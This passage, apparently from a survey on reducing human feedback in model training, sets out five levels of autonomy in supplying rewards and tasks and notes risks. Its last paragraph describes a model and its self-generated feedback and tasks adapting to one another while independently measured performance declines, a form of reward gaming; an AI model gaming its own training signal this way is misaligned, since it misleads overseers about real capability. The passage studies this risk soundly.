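| L0 | A human answer, preference or test for each task | A new target for every task |
| L1 | A reusable judge built from human criteria | The criteria and most of the tasks |
| L2 | The model's own confidence or agreement, a stored reference, or results in an environment | Most of the tasks and environments |
| L3 | Similar sources, applied to tasks that the system generates or selects | Broad goals, constraints and starting conditions |
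| L4 | Feedback that develops together with the tasks and the model | Goals, safety limits and independent checks |

The last level is an ideal. Training on mathematics with an answer key belongs at the first level, even though a program does the scoring, because someone has to provide an answer for every new problem. The rules of Go were enough to score all 29 million of AlphaGo Zero's games. Its success is hard to extend largely because it is hard to find other tasks where one fixed check works for an unlimited number of attempts. Creative writing and open-ended questions may have many good answers, whose quality depends on the context.

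Reducing human input also introduces new errors. If a model is rewarded when its own answers agree, training can reinforce a mistake they share. If it generates its own tasks, they may be impossible, too easy or all alike. Yang and colleagues recommend evaluating the model, its feedback and its tasks separately, because the three can adapt to one another while performance by any independent standard stagnates or declines.
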